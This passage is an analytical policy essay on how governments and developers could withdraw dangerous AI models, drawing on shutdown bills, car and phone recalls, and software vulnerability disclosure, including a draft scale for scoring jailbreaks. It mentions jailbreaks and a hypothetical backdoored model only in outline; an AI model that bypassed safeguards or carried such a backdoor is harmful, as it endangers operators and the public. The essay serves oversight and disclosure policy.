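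The bills could also conflict if Congress passed both as introduced. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law could authorise federal officials to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. The Kill Switch Act does not mention that section. A developer could therefore challenge a Homeland Security order during an emergency by arguing that only Commerce had the power to issue it.

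### Due process and political misuse

Supporters of a shutdown law argue that officials will intervene in an emergency anyway, and would do it better with rules written in advance. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu wrote. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado argues that companies should get written notice, time to fix the problem and a way to appeal. She cites the limited return of Mythos 5 as proof that the government had milder options than a worldwide shutdown.

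In June, the administration said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, while Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that produced a harmful result. Written reasons would have helped by giving both sides a document to argue about. The FRONTIER Act would require an order to describe the danger, any corrective action that could remove it and the conditions for lifting the order.

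The main objection is that officials could use a shutdown power against companies they dislike. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, warns that letting an agency decide which models are safe invites political retaliation, especially because AI can produce speech that officials may want to punish. He mainly criticizes approval before release, but a power to shut down models afterwards carries the same risk. He still considers the current improvised system even worse than formal licensing, and he also wants Congress to pass a law with checks on the executive.

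The June shutdown weakens the objection to having any shutdown law, because the government shut down a model without one. Whether a new law would increase the danger of misuse depends on whether it replaces the improvised powers or adds to them. The FRONTIER Act would largely replace them by making any other federal action against a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk unenforceable, though officials could try to get around this by giving a different reason, such as espionage. The Kill Switch Act would leave export controls available and add a new power with a very broad trigger, so the objection is much stronger against it.

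A serious weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that, except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The developer could request a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, but the Secretary or an official the Secretary chose would run that hearing. An order could keep a model offline for 45 days, compared with 18 days under the June controls, and then lapse without a judge having looked at the evidence. A model that earned $10 million a day would lose $450 million in sales over those 45 days.

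Courts could review these orders sooner without slowing an emergency response. American surveillance law lets the Attorney General authorise some urgent wiretaps immediately, provided the government applies to a court within seven days. A shutdown law could work the same way, keeping the model off while a judge examined the evidence, in secret if necessary. A hosted model that was wrongly shut down can be restored within hours of a ruling, so it is reasonable to shut it down before the hearing, as long as the hearing comes quickly.

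Maldonado would also require the government to show that a dangerous capability isn't already available from open-weight or foreign models before it restricts a hosted American model. This is a good rule for jailbreaks, since attackers can switch models, but it would be a bad one for a model that was itself breaking into computers. Those break-ins would be just as harmful if a similar model existed elsewhere, and stopping the model would still stop them.

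Arbitrary shutdowns could also make later withdrawals harder by driving customers to open weights. Maldonado calls the June order a gift to Chinese open-weight developers, whose models no American authority can recall. Just Security quotes the French politician Bruno Retailleau, who wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". A hospital or foreign ministry with the same worry can run downloaded weights on its own machines. That protects it against a politically motivated order, but would also put its copy out of reach if the model turned out to be dangerous.

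## Finding operators and getting them to act: evidence from product recalls

An order to withdraw a model works only if it reaches the people who run the model and they act on it. Makers of cars, phones and toys face a similar task when they find a dangerous fault in a product they have already sold. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls in the United States, handled 1,000 of them in 2023, covering over 39 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. It also publishes how many owners respond, so there is plenty of evidence about how people react to recalls.

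### A vehicle recall, step by step

According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), a recall begins when the manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or fails a federal safety standard. Manufacturers start most recalls without pressure from the agency. NHTSA influenced 123 of the 997 recalls in 2025, but those 123 covered about half of the affected products, according to its *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). With an AI model, the developer or an outside evaluator would have to find the defect, and they have no agreed standard for what counts as one. This is partly why Anthropic and the US government could disagree about whether Fable 5 had a serious fault.

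GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a study by Congress's audit office, explains that the manufacturer then has five working days to notify NHTSA. The manufacturer's report identifies the product, describes the danger and sets out plans for a free remedy. A developer could write a similar report about a model, but it would have trouble identifying the product. A carmaker knows which cars it built, but people who download a model can compress it, retrain it or merge it with another, and the developer may never hear about the results.

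Next, the manufacturer traces the owners, usually by getting their addresses from the state motor vehicle departments where they register their cars. Each car also has its own identification number, which the owner can enter on NHTSA's website to check for recalls. Nobody keeps a comparable register of who holds copies of an open-weight model, and the copies have no individual numbers because they are identical files.

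The manufacturer has to write to owners by first-class mail within 60 days of its report. If the remedy isn't ready, it sends an interim letter and writes again later. A developer could email its contracted hosts within minutes, but most other operators would hear about the withdrawal only through a public announcement or from someone who knows them.

In most car recalls, the owner takes the car to a dealer, who repairs it for free. Similarly, when AWS and GitHub withdrew Fable 5, they pointed customers to other models that were already running. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model has no equivalent of a dealer. It has to stop the server, choose and test another model, and pay for all of this itself.

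Finally, the manufacturer reports its progress to NHTSA every quarter for two years, and then once a year for three more. NHTSA uses these reports to calculate the completion rate:

completion rate = vehicles remedied / (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach)

NHTSA counts a vehicle as remedied even if a dealer inspected it and found that it didn't need a repair. Deducting scrapped and exported cars from the total makes sense, since a scrapped car can't crash and an American dealer can't fix a car that is now in another country. For a model, such deductions would hide the most worrying copies. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, of which operators stop 700, while 200 keep running abroad and thieves run another 50. NHTSA's formula would leave out the copies abroad and the stolen ones, giving a completion rate of 700/750, or 93%, with 300 copies still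 running.

NHTSA also acknowledges that it can't verify the numbers manufacturers send it. A developer would be worse off, because it would first have to collect the numbers from operators, most of which have no duty to reply.

### How many car owners respond

NHTSA normally measures recall completion at the fifth quarterly report, about 15 months after the remedy becomes available. By then, owners had obtained repairs for 60% of the vehicles that major manufacturers recalled between 2014 and 2018, according to NHTSA's *Report to Congress on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2021). GAO puts the 15-month rate at 69% for passenger vehicles recalled in 2018. For major manufacturers' recalls from 2010 to 2022, the rate was 61% overall, ranging from 52% for 2015 recalls to 69% for 2022 recalls.

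NHTSA's newest completion rates are slightly higher, at 67.0% for recalls in 2023 and 73.4% for recalls in 2024, but they also include heavy vehicles and school buses. They aren't clear evidence of progress, because the rate in the same series was 73.0% for 2018 and then fell to 61.5% for 2021.

Averages also hide how much recalls differ. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* includes rates from 0% to 100% for recalls that reached their eighth quarterly report in 2025. Two of the strongest predictors of a recall's completion rate are the age of the vehicles and the delay before a remedy is ready, as these NHTSA figures show. The agency doesn't receive the age of every car, so it classifies each recall by its oldest vehicle.

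| Type of recall | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| Oldest vehicle up to 3 years old (recalls of 2018–2022) | 84.1% |
| Oldest vehicle 4 to 9 years old (recalls of 2018–2022) | 62.6% |
| Oldest vehicle at least 10 years old (recalls of 2018–2022) | 34.2% |
| Remedy available within 60 days (recalls of 2010–2022) | About 67% |
| Remedy available only after a year (recalls of 2010–2022) | About 45% |

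The effect of age is probably mostly due to manufacturers losing contact with owners. New cars go back to the manufacturer's dealers for warranty work, and the dealers know the first buyer. Older cars change hands, and their owners are more likely to use an independent garage. A developer would similarly lose contact with a model's operators as the employees who installed it left, or as hosts passed copies to customers. But people replace AI models much faster than cars, so many operators would have stopped running an old model before anyone asked them to. A developer might have lost touch with most holders of a two-year-old model, but few of their copies would still be running.

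The effect of delay is harder to interpret. Owners may lose interest after hearing that a dealer has no parts, but long delays are also common in huge recalls of old cars, which would have low repair rates anyway. Switching off a model requires no parts, but operators may have to wait for a replacement that does the same job. A developer should therefore have one ready when it sends the notice, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

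### Owners who are not on any register

Completion rates are much lower for products that owners don't have to register. NHTSA also oversees recalls of tyres, child seats and other equipment. For recalls of these products between 2021 and 2024, annual completion rates ranged from 5.3% to 57.3%, and all but one of the 12 were below 40%. The agency attributes the gap with vehicles chiefly to state registration, which makes car owners easier to find.

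The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees recalls of household goods, has a similar problem. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65% for 865 cases in fiscal years 2014 to 2016, which is comparable to NHTSA's results but includes goods that manufacturers, distributors and retailers still had in stock. A company that recalled a million heaters, with 600,000 still in warehouses, could correct 62.4% of them even if only 6% of buyers responded.

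That 6% is realistic. Registria (2018), a company that helps brands register their customers, cites CPSC data for fiscal years 2013 to 2016. Recalls announced only by press release had a correction rate of 6%, while those where companies contacted buyers directly by mail, phone or email reached 50%. Registria has an interest in this comparison, but CPSC staff also concluded that direct notice works best. Some of the difference may be due to the products, since companies are more likely to have addresses for buyers of expensive goods, and those buyers have more reason to claim a refund.

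Suppose a developer can contact 100 of a model's 1,000 operators directly and must rely on press coverage to reach the other 900. At the CPSC's rates, 50 of the first group and 54 of the second would respond, or about 10% of all operators. If the developer could contact all 1,000 directly, 500 would respond. A developer that counted only its own servers and contracted clouds could still report a high completion rate, just as a company can when most of the recalled products it counts are still in its warehouses.

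A developer could build a register by asking for people's details before they download a model. This would record the people who downloaded it, but not anyone they passed it to. When a car is sold, the new owner must register it, and police can stop a car without valid plates. It is much harder to notice that somebody has copied a file. People who planned to misuse the model could also give false names, and some honest companies would avoid a register that a government could use to cut them off for political reasons.

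Cloud companies may be able to reach operators without a register of copies. State car registers work for recalls partly because people already have to register their cars to drive legally. For a large model, the nearest equivalent is an account for renting chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for Kimi K3, so a cloud company could forward a withdrawal notice to every customer renting that many, even if it didn't know which of them ran K3. This would reach many operators who had never given the developer their names, but it would miss companies that own their chips and would work badly for small models that run on a single machine.

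### What got more owners to act

The largest vehicle recall in US history involved airbags made by the Japanese company Takata, which could explode and throw metal at people in the car. According to GAO, the airbags had killed 27 people and injured more than 400 in the United States. The case resembles withdrawing an AI model from many operators because 19 manufacturers had put the same dangerous part in their cars and each had to recall its own. NHTSA coordinated the recalls and decided which cars should get the scarce replacement parts first, based on each car's age and exposure to heat and humidity.

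Recall results varied widely between manufacturers. NHTSA found that by the fifth quarterly report, Mercedes-Benz had completed 12.2% of its Takata repairs, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls. The gap was much smaller at Honda. Two hosts of the same AI model could differ just as much, so a regulator would need separate figures from each.

The manufacturers eventually reached almost 80% overall. They contacted owners at least once a month by certified mail, postcards, email, phone and social media, and described the danger more bluntly and with pictures. They also offered loan cars, towing and repairs at the owner's home. The results are encouraging because many of the cars were old and belonged to people who had ignored earlier letters, but they took years. A developer dealing with an urgent danger would have to do the same work in days.

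Who sends the notice also matters. One manufacturer told GAO that its completion rates rose by 150% to 350% after state motor vehicle departments sent recall letters under their own letterhead. A rate can rise by 350% only if it starts at 22% or less, so these recalls had probably been going badly. Maryland added recall notices to registration renewals for over a million vehicles, and by the end of the programme owners had dealt with about 37% of the recalls listed. Almost half of those repairs were for recalls at least two years old. There was no comparison group, but so many owners probably wouldn't have dealt with such old recalls without the notices. A company running K3 might likewise take a warning more seriously from its own government or cloud provider than from Moonshot.

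Manufacturers also got results by saving owners the trip to a dealer. One completed 31% of its monthly repairs through a mobile repair team. The easiest remedy for owners is a software update that the manufacturer sends wirelessly. NHTSA officials told GAO that recalls fixed this way have very high completion rates because owners have to do so little.

A developer can fix a hosted model remotely, as manufacturers can with some cars, but an open-weight model on someone else's machine is more like an old car that never connects to its maker.

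### The Samsung Galaxy Note 7

Samsung used a remote update to finish one of the most successful consumer recalls on record, but it needed phone companies to deliver the update, and the largest one refused at first. The Galaxy Note 7 went on sale in August 2016, and some of its batteries soon caught fire. Samsung announced a recall of 2.5 million phones on 2 September (Pressman, 2016, *Here’s How Samsung Will Disable Unreturned Galaxy Note 7 Devices*). Two weeks later, the CPSC formally recalled the million phones sold in the United States.

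Then some of the replacement phones overheated too. Samsung discontinued the Note 7 on 11 October, and two days later Kaye (2016) announced in *Statement from U.S. CPSC Chairman Elliot F. Kaye Regarding the Official Recall* that the recall now covered the replacements. Customers of a withdrawn AI model could also face a second withdrawal, since a closely related replacement might share the first model's flaw.

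Owners could choose a refund or another phone. Samsung added a $100 credit for those who chose another Samsung phone and a $25 credit for those who switched brands or took the refund. By early November, owners had exchanged nearly 85% of the recalled phones in the United States. Samsung then announced an update that stopped the battery from charging beyond 60% and showed a warning whenever the owner charged the phone, restarted it or turned on the screen.

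On 9 December, with more than 93% of the phones back, Samsung announced that a final update would stop the rest from charging at all, starting on 19 December. Verizon, the largest US carrier, said the same day that it would not take part because of the "added risk this could pose to Galaxy Note7 users" who had no other phone and might need to call family, a doctor or the emergency services.

Android Authority's *Verizon to roll out Galaxy Note 7 battery killing update after all* (2016) reported that Verizon agreed within a week to release the update. Verizon (2016) said it would wait until 5 January so that customers could still call for help during the holiday travel season. According to MacRumors (2016), AT&T chose the same date, T-Mobile chose 27 December and Sprint chose 8 January.

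Pressman (2017), in *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won't Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones*, reported on 17 January that thousands of Verizon's customers were still using their phones even after the update, perhaps because they had avoided installing it. Verizon decided to block the phones' outgoing calls except to 911 and its own customer service, and Android Authority reported that it might also bill those customers. A week later, Kaye (2017), in *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*, put the consumer response at 97% and contrasted it with the "dangerously low" response to many other recalls.

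Most of this success came before Samsung disabled any phones. The share still in use fell from about 15% in early November to 7% in December and 3% in late January. The updates probably contributed to both drops, but Samsung and the carriers kept sending notices and offering money throughout, so the effects can't be separated. Unlike most manufacturers, Samsung also had little trouble finding owners, because carriers know who their customers are and can see which phones connect to their networks.

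Verizon's objection was reasonable, at least for customers who had only one phone. It had little to gain from keeping Note 7s in use, since customers who switched phones would still need a carrier, which makes its stated reason more believable. But it refused the update for all its customers, when only some lacked another phone. The emergency-only restriction it introduced in January was better targeted, because owners could still call an ambulance but had almost no other reason to keep the phone. The battery could still catch fire until they returned it.

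A cloud provider might refuse to stop a model for a similar reason, such as a hospital using it to sort emergency patients. The party ordering the withdrawal could ask the provider to name the customers at risk, explain what would happen to them and set a date for the shutdown. If five of its 500 customers were hospitals with nothing to switch to, the provider could cut off the other 495 at once. But because the provider earns revenue while the model keeps running, it should have to provide more evidence than Verizon did.

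### How far the comparison holds

Car owners get a safer car from a free recall repair, yet about a quarter of the vehicles recalled in 2024 were still unrepaired after more than a year. An operator that stops running a model loses a working tool and perhaps its customers, so one might expect a smaller share of operators to comply.

However, operators can comply much more easily than car owners. GAO found that convenience strongly influences whether owners get a repair, and a car owner may have to drive to a dealer and spend hours without the car. Stopping a server takes one command, and a company that runs a 64-chip cluster has staff who can read a technical notice. Still, professional management doesn't guarantee a quick response. The General Services Administration, which leases more than 227,000 vehicles to US government agencies, has almost 12% of them under recall at any time. Even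 an organised fleet always has a backlog, though the 12% is not a completion rate, because new recalls keep arriving.

US law also treats businesses and private owners differently. Rental companies may not rent out a car with an open recall, but federal law doesn't require individual owners to have their cars repaired. A similar rule for models would forbid hosts from selling access to a recalled model but wouldn't apply to people who run it for their own use. It would be easier to enforce than a rule for everyone, and it would cover most of the model's use if that use were concentrated among a few large hosts.

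Samsung's payments suggest that a developer could also pay operators to cooperate. In the first game described earlier, where each of 100 operators gains 9 by staying, a payment of slightly more than 9 would persuade each one to withdraw. Paying all 100 would cost just over 900 and produce a benefit of 10,000. But while Samsung got the phones back, an operator could take the money, delete one copy of the model and keep another.

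A faulty car mainly endangers its driver and the people nearby. Owners are more likely to get a repair if they think the defect is dangerous, so it made sense to show them pictures of exploding airbags. Similar warnings would work less well on operators of an AI model if most of the victims were strangers to them.

This difference also affects how much harm a given completion rate prevents. Repairing 73% of a batch of cars might prevent about 73% of the injuries, or somewhat less if the remaining cars are the most dangerous. The unrepaired Takata cars were mostly older ones, and the airbags became more dangerous with age. If 73.4% of a model's 1,000 operators stopped running it, 266 would remain. If one copy is enough to cause the harm, and each operator has a 1% chance per year of serving the wrong person, as assumed earlier, the yearly chance of harm would still be 93%. Even at the Note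 7's 97% completion rate, 30 operators would remain and the yearly chance of harm would be 26%.

Some operators who never answer a notice will have stopped anyway. In 32 recalls that the CPSC studied, only about 25% of the consumers believed to be using the product contacted the company. The commission warned that correction rates probably understate how well a notice worked, partly because some people keep a product but use it more carefully. Similarly, a company that ignored a developer's email might have moved to a newer model months earlier. Without a way to detect copies still in use, the developer couldn't tell that company from one still running the withdrawn model.

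Recall statistics also depend on the number of products not growing after the notice. Suppose 700 of a model's 1,000 operators stop running it, but news of the withdrawal leads 200 other people to download it from mirrors and run it. The completion rate among the original operators would be 70%, but the total number of operators would fall by only half. Samsung could prevent such growth by ending production. A developer that has published its weights can't stop others from copying them, but it can at least take down its own download page before sending the first notice.

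## Warning operators without helping attackers: evidence from vulnerability disclosure

A public warning about an AI model can be riskier than one about a faulty phone. Samsung could publicise the Note 7's battery fault as widely as it liked, because the warning didn't help anyone attack phone owners. But if a developer announces that one of its models will help people break into hospital computers, criminals will read the announcement too. Software companies have faced this problem for decades. They usually tell the people who can fix a flaw first, and everyone else once the fix is ready.

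### How a software flaw becomes public

Security researchers call this procedure coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, is a standard description of it. A typical case goes like this:

1. Someone finds a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, meaning the company or project that maintains the software, with enough detail to reproduce it.
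2. The vendor checks whether the flaw is real and new, and how much damage an attacker could do with it. This step is called triage.
3. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if the flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator such as CERT finds the right people and helps them agree on a timetable.
4. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret for an agreed period, the embargo, while the vendors prepare fixes.
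5. The vendors release their fixes at the same time.
6. They publish an advisory that names the affected versions, and operators install the fix.

CERT normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report even if there is no fix, so that a vendor can't keep it secret forever.

The vendors release together because a fix reveals the flaw. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed and attack computers that still run the old one. A vendor that releases early therefore protects its own customers but puts the other vendors' customers at risk. A host that stops serving an AI model reveals less, since outsiders learn that something is wrong but don't learn what the problem is.

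Vendors often copy the same free software into their products, so one flaw can affect dozens of companies. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, wrote *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* for such cases. The guidelines advise companies to build relationships before they need them, use a coordinator where that helps, and respond quickly if news of the flaw gets out early.

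### How the chance of a leak grows

Telling more parties before publication means that more of them are ready on the day, but any of them could leak the secret. If they leak independently, the chance of at least one leak follows the same formula as the unilateralist's curse, with n parties who each have a chance p of leaking:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Parties told | Each leaks with probability 0.1% | Each leaks with probability 1% | Each leaks with probability 3% |
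|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 19 | 2% | 17% | 44% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | 99.8% |

A model's developer can reduce the risk of a leak by telling some parties later than others. Suppose each party has a 1% chance of leaking over a ten-week embargo, or about 0.1% a week. Telling 200 parties at the start gives an 87% chance of a leak. Telling ten at the start and the other 190 in the last week gives about 25%. If hosts needed only a day's notice to switch off a model, telling all 200 one day ahead would give about 3%. The real risk is probably higher in the last few days, when more people are working on the release and have more to leak.

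Which operators the developer warns also matters. In the earlier example, ten hosts carried 90% of a model's capacity and 990 small operators shared the rest. Warning a large host adds about one percentage point to the chance of a leak and covers 9% of the capacity, while warning one more small operator adds nearly as much risk and covers only 0.01%. If harm is proportional to capacity, the developer should warn the ten hosts first and tell the others at publication. If a single copy can do all the damage, warning ten hosts early achieves little, and warnings to all 1,000 operators would almost certainly leak.

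The formula leaves out the chance that an outsider discovers the flaw independently. If that chance is 50% during the embargo, telling ten parties instead of 200 reduces the total chance of exposure from 93% to 55%, a smaller reduction than in the table.

### Heartbleed, 2014

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Zakir Durumeric and colleagues reconstructed the disclosure and measured the response.

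Only a small group knew about the flaw before it became public. A Google researcher found it in March, and Google fixed its own servers before telling the OpenSSL project on 1 April. Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver web pages for many other companies, also heard early. Then Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found the same flaw independently. OpenSSL published its fix on 7 April, the day it learned of the second discovery. Most companies got no warning, and Yahoo was still vulnerable the next day.

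Durumeric and colleagues found no evidence of attacks before publication. The first attacks they detected came less than 24 hours afterward, and they eventually traced attempts to almost 700 sources.

Operators responded quickly at first. Among the million most popular websites, between 24% and 55% of those that offered encrypted connections were vulnerable at the start. Two days later the figure was 11%, and almost two months later still about 3%. So operators had fixed at least half of the vulnerable sites within two days and about nine in ten within two months. They responded much faster than car owners do to recalls, probably because they could install the fix from their desks.

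Durumeric and colleagues also ran an experiment on the operators who hadn't responded. Three weeks after publication, they emailed half of those they could find and delayed emailing the rest. Over the next eight days, 39.5% of the first group fixed their servers, compared with 26.8% of the second. Heartbleed had already been in the news around the world, yet a direct message still raised the rate by almost half. This is better evidence for direct notice than the recall statistics in the previous section because the operators emailed first were chosen at random.

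The researchers could find these operators because testing a server over the internet revealed whether it was vulnerable. A developer could test public hosts of a model in a similar way, but not a copy on a company's internal network.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Roughly 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The maintainers had told far more parties in advance than OpenSSL had, and the information leaked.

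According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the underlying memory problem in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody then knew how to attack it, and every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. PHP's security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree on which drawback to accept, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation called the delay a structural failure, and the team has begun moving to majority decisions. A group of hosts that needed unanimous agreement to withdraw a model could get stuck in the same way, particularly if the danger were still theoretical.

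On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that the problem was exploitable. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the security firm Wiz followed on 24 August with another way to attack it. Fixing it became the top priority for the Foundation's security staff, and the maintainers planned to publish on 22 October. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) quotes Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member, as saying that close to 100 vendors had joined the embargo by then. If each of 100 vendors independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%.

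The timeline below combines the Foundation's and Barnes's accounts, Amazon's observations as reproduced in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026), and data from CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaw on a decoy server that Amazon runs to observe attackers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers begin circulating online |
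| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon finds the first of several demonstration attacks |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes fixed versions |
| 21 October, 10:37 | CrowdSec, a security company, blocks a request aimed at the flaw |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the official fixes |

The secret leaked in several ways. A user of the forum Hacker News posted the catalogue numbers to warn others who maintain PHP. The user said they hadn't known about an embargo, in an apology quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. So more people knew than the number of vendors on the list suggested. The security firm watchTowr then confirmed the rumour, according to Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026). Calif, which had reported the problem in August, accidentally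 published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies spread and sped up other people's attempts, according to the Foundation's account, reported in Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026).

The maintainers moved the release forward by a day. They couldn't publish at once because distributors were still packaging the fix. In their advance notice, they gave the hour of the release but no details of the flaws, and they reserved the right to publish sooner if details came out or attacks began (Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*).

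Chainguard then released its fixed versions more than six hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other security vendors had confirmed real attacks and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. Adermann replied that people had only been probing, and that Chainguard had acted without consulting the PHP team. Barnes agreed with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so probing isn't enough reason to end an embargo.

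Barnes has the better argument about probing, though Amazon's later findings make Lorenc's worry look more reasonable than it did that week. Both sides accepted that real attacks would justify an early release, but they disagreed about whether any had happened. Because close to 100 vendors could each act alone, the embargo was open to the unilateralist's curse. Those who set an embargo on news of a dangerous model should therefore state in advance what evidence ends it and who judges that evidence.

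### What the PHP embargo achieved

Many operators took their sites offline before the fixes arrived. Krazit (2026) reported in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that they did so as a precaution, and Greig put the number of sites taken offline that Wednesday in the hundreds. Irei (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access, and asks whether the reaction was excessive.

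The attacks were small for flaws in software this common. By 25 October, CrowdSec had counted 1,187 internet addresses that had tried to exploit the flaws, with new ones appearing at a steady rate of about 130 a day. A decoy server recorded the first confirmed success on 24 October. The security firm Dream then found signs of a campaign that had taken over 25 servers, including some in an environment linked to the US government. No public attack worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation. One explanation Tsai cites is that the attack depends on the order in which a server handles requests, and other visitors to a busy site keep disrupting that order.

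That was partly luck, and nobody deciding whether to close a website on 21 October could have counted on it. A site closed for a few hours is also easy to reopen. So most of those operators probably made a sensible decision, even though the attack they feared never came.

The embargo probably helped too. It kept the details out of public view for ten weeks, and the Foundation knew of no working attack in circulation when it released the fixes. The distributors lost about a day because of the leak. But someone tried to exploit the flaw at least once during the embargo, and Amazon doesn't know how that attacker learned of it.

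Independent discovery may be a bigger threat to future embargoes than gossip. Lorenc says that one of the original researchers told Chainguard on 16 October that something was coming in PHP, and that Chainguard found the problem itself that night, using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. The hint identified only the software. A developer that asked hosts to stop serving a model "for reasons we will explain next week" would be giving a similar hint, and its competitors, customers and enemies could start testing the model that evening. A vague notice may therefore keep the details secret for only hours, rather than weeks as it once did.

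Reaching everyone who ran PHP was harder than preparing the fix. A count that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 (15%) were on versions too old to get an official fix, and only 85,000 were on the newest versions available before the emergency release. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be fixed. Operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). A company that buys software with an AI model inside could have the same difficulty working out whether it is affected, because the supplier may not have told it which model the software uses.

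Intermediaries made it easier to protect servers. The web host DreamHost installed the fixes across its whole network, so its customers didn't have to. CrowdSec had a filter in place 3 hours and 47 minutes before the official fix, and the filter blocked attacks on servers that were still vulnerable. Large hosts of an open-weight model could similarly filter dangerous requests while they prepared to withdraw it.

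Outsiders could also follow the repairs. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* scans the internet and shows which PHP versions servers report, country by country.

In November the maintainers fixed seven more critical problems, one of which was an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Operators who had responded promptly in October had to respond again.

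### Reporting flaws in AI models

Someone who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI model often has no obvious place to report it, and may not know which other models share it. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed three remedies in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would open reporting programmes that cover more than conventional security flaws, and would promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Shared infrastructure would send each report to every developer and other party the flaw might affect.

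The third proposal matters most for a withdrawal. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards may work on other companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. Hosts of an open-weight model also need to know, because each runs its own filters. A coordinator could decide which developers and hosts to tell first, as CERT does for software. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If six developers and 19 hosts each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be 22%.

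A coordinator would need staff too. PHP's security team published 15 flaws between 1 July and mid-October and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Reports about AI models could be harder to sort, because a model may give a dangerous answer once and refuse the next ten times. With too few people, a coordinator would be slow to notice a report that justified a withdrawal.

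### A severity score for bypassed safeguards

Software vendors rate the severity of flaws on a common 0-to-10 scale called CVSS. Both PHP flaws scored 9.2. AI developers had no equivalent in June 2026, when Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to the model's shutdown and the two sides couldn't agree on how serious the reported problem was. On 30 June, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which scores jailbreaks on four criteria.

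| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | It gives even experts a large advantage |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already well known online |

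For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also planned to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, tell government officials about significant jailbreaks, and take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

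The criteria are sensible, and the first one addresses the central dispute of June. According to Anthropic, other models could produce everything in Amazon's report, so the jailbreak would have scored low on capability gain. But Anthropic had just argued for that conclusion when it proposed the scale, so an outside body should probably do the scoring when a government is considering a shutdown.

The June draft set neither a numerical scale nor a rule for combining the four scores, and the choice of rule could greatly change the result. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3, and a jailbreak scores 0 on capability gain and 3 on everything else. Adding the scores gives 9 out of 12, which looks serious, while multiplying them gives 0. Multiplying makes more sense for this criterion, since even a well-known, easy jailbreak does little harm if it adds no new capability.

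A jailbreak's score for capability gain would also fall as competitors' models caught up, even though attackers could do as much damage as before. A low score would then be a good reason not to withdraw that one model, but it wouldn't show that the ability had become less dangerous.

A score for withdrawal would also need to cover who can apply a fix and how many copies would remain without it. A jailbreak may hardly matter for an open-weight model, because someone who runs the weights can remove its safeguards altogether.

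### When the only advice is to stop

Disclosure works for software because most operators want the fix. Somebody who runs a vulnerable web server is the likely victim of an attack, so a warning gives them a reason to act and a way to protect themselves. Some flaws in AI models also put the operator at risk. If a model contains a backdoor that lets outsiders steal documents from the companies running it, those companies will want to know, and most will stop using the model even if there is no corrected version.

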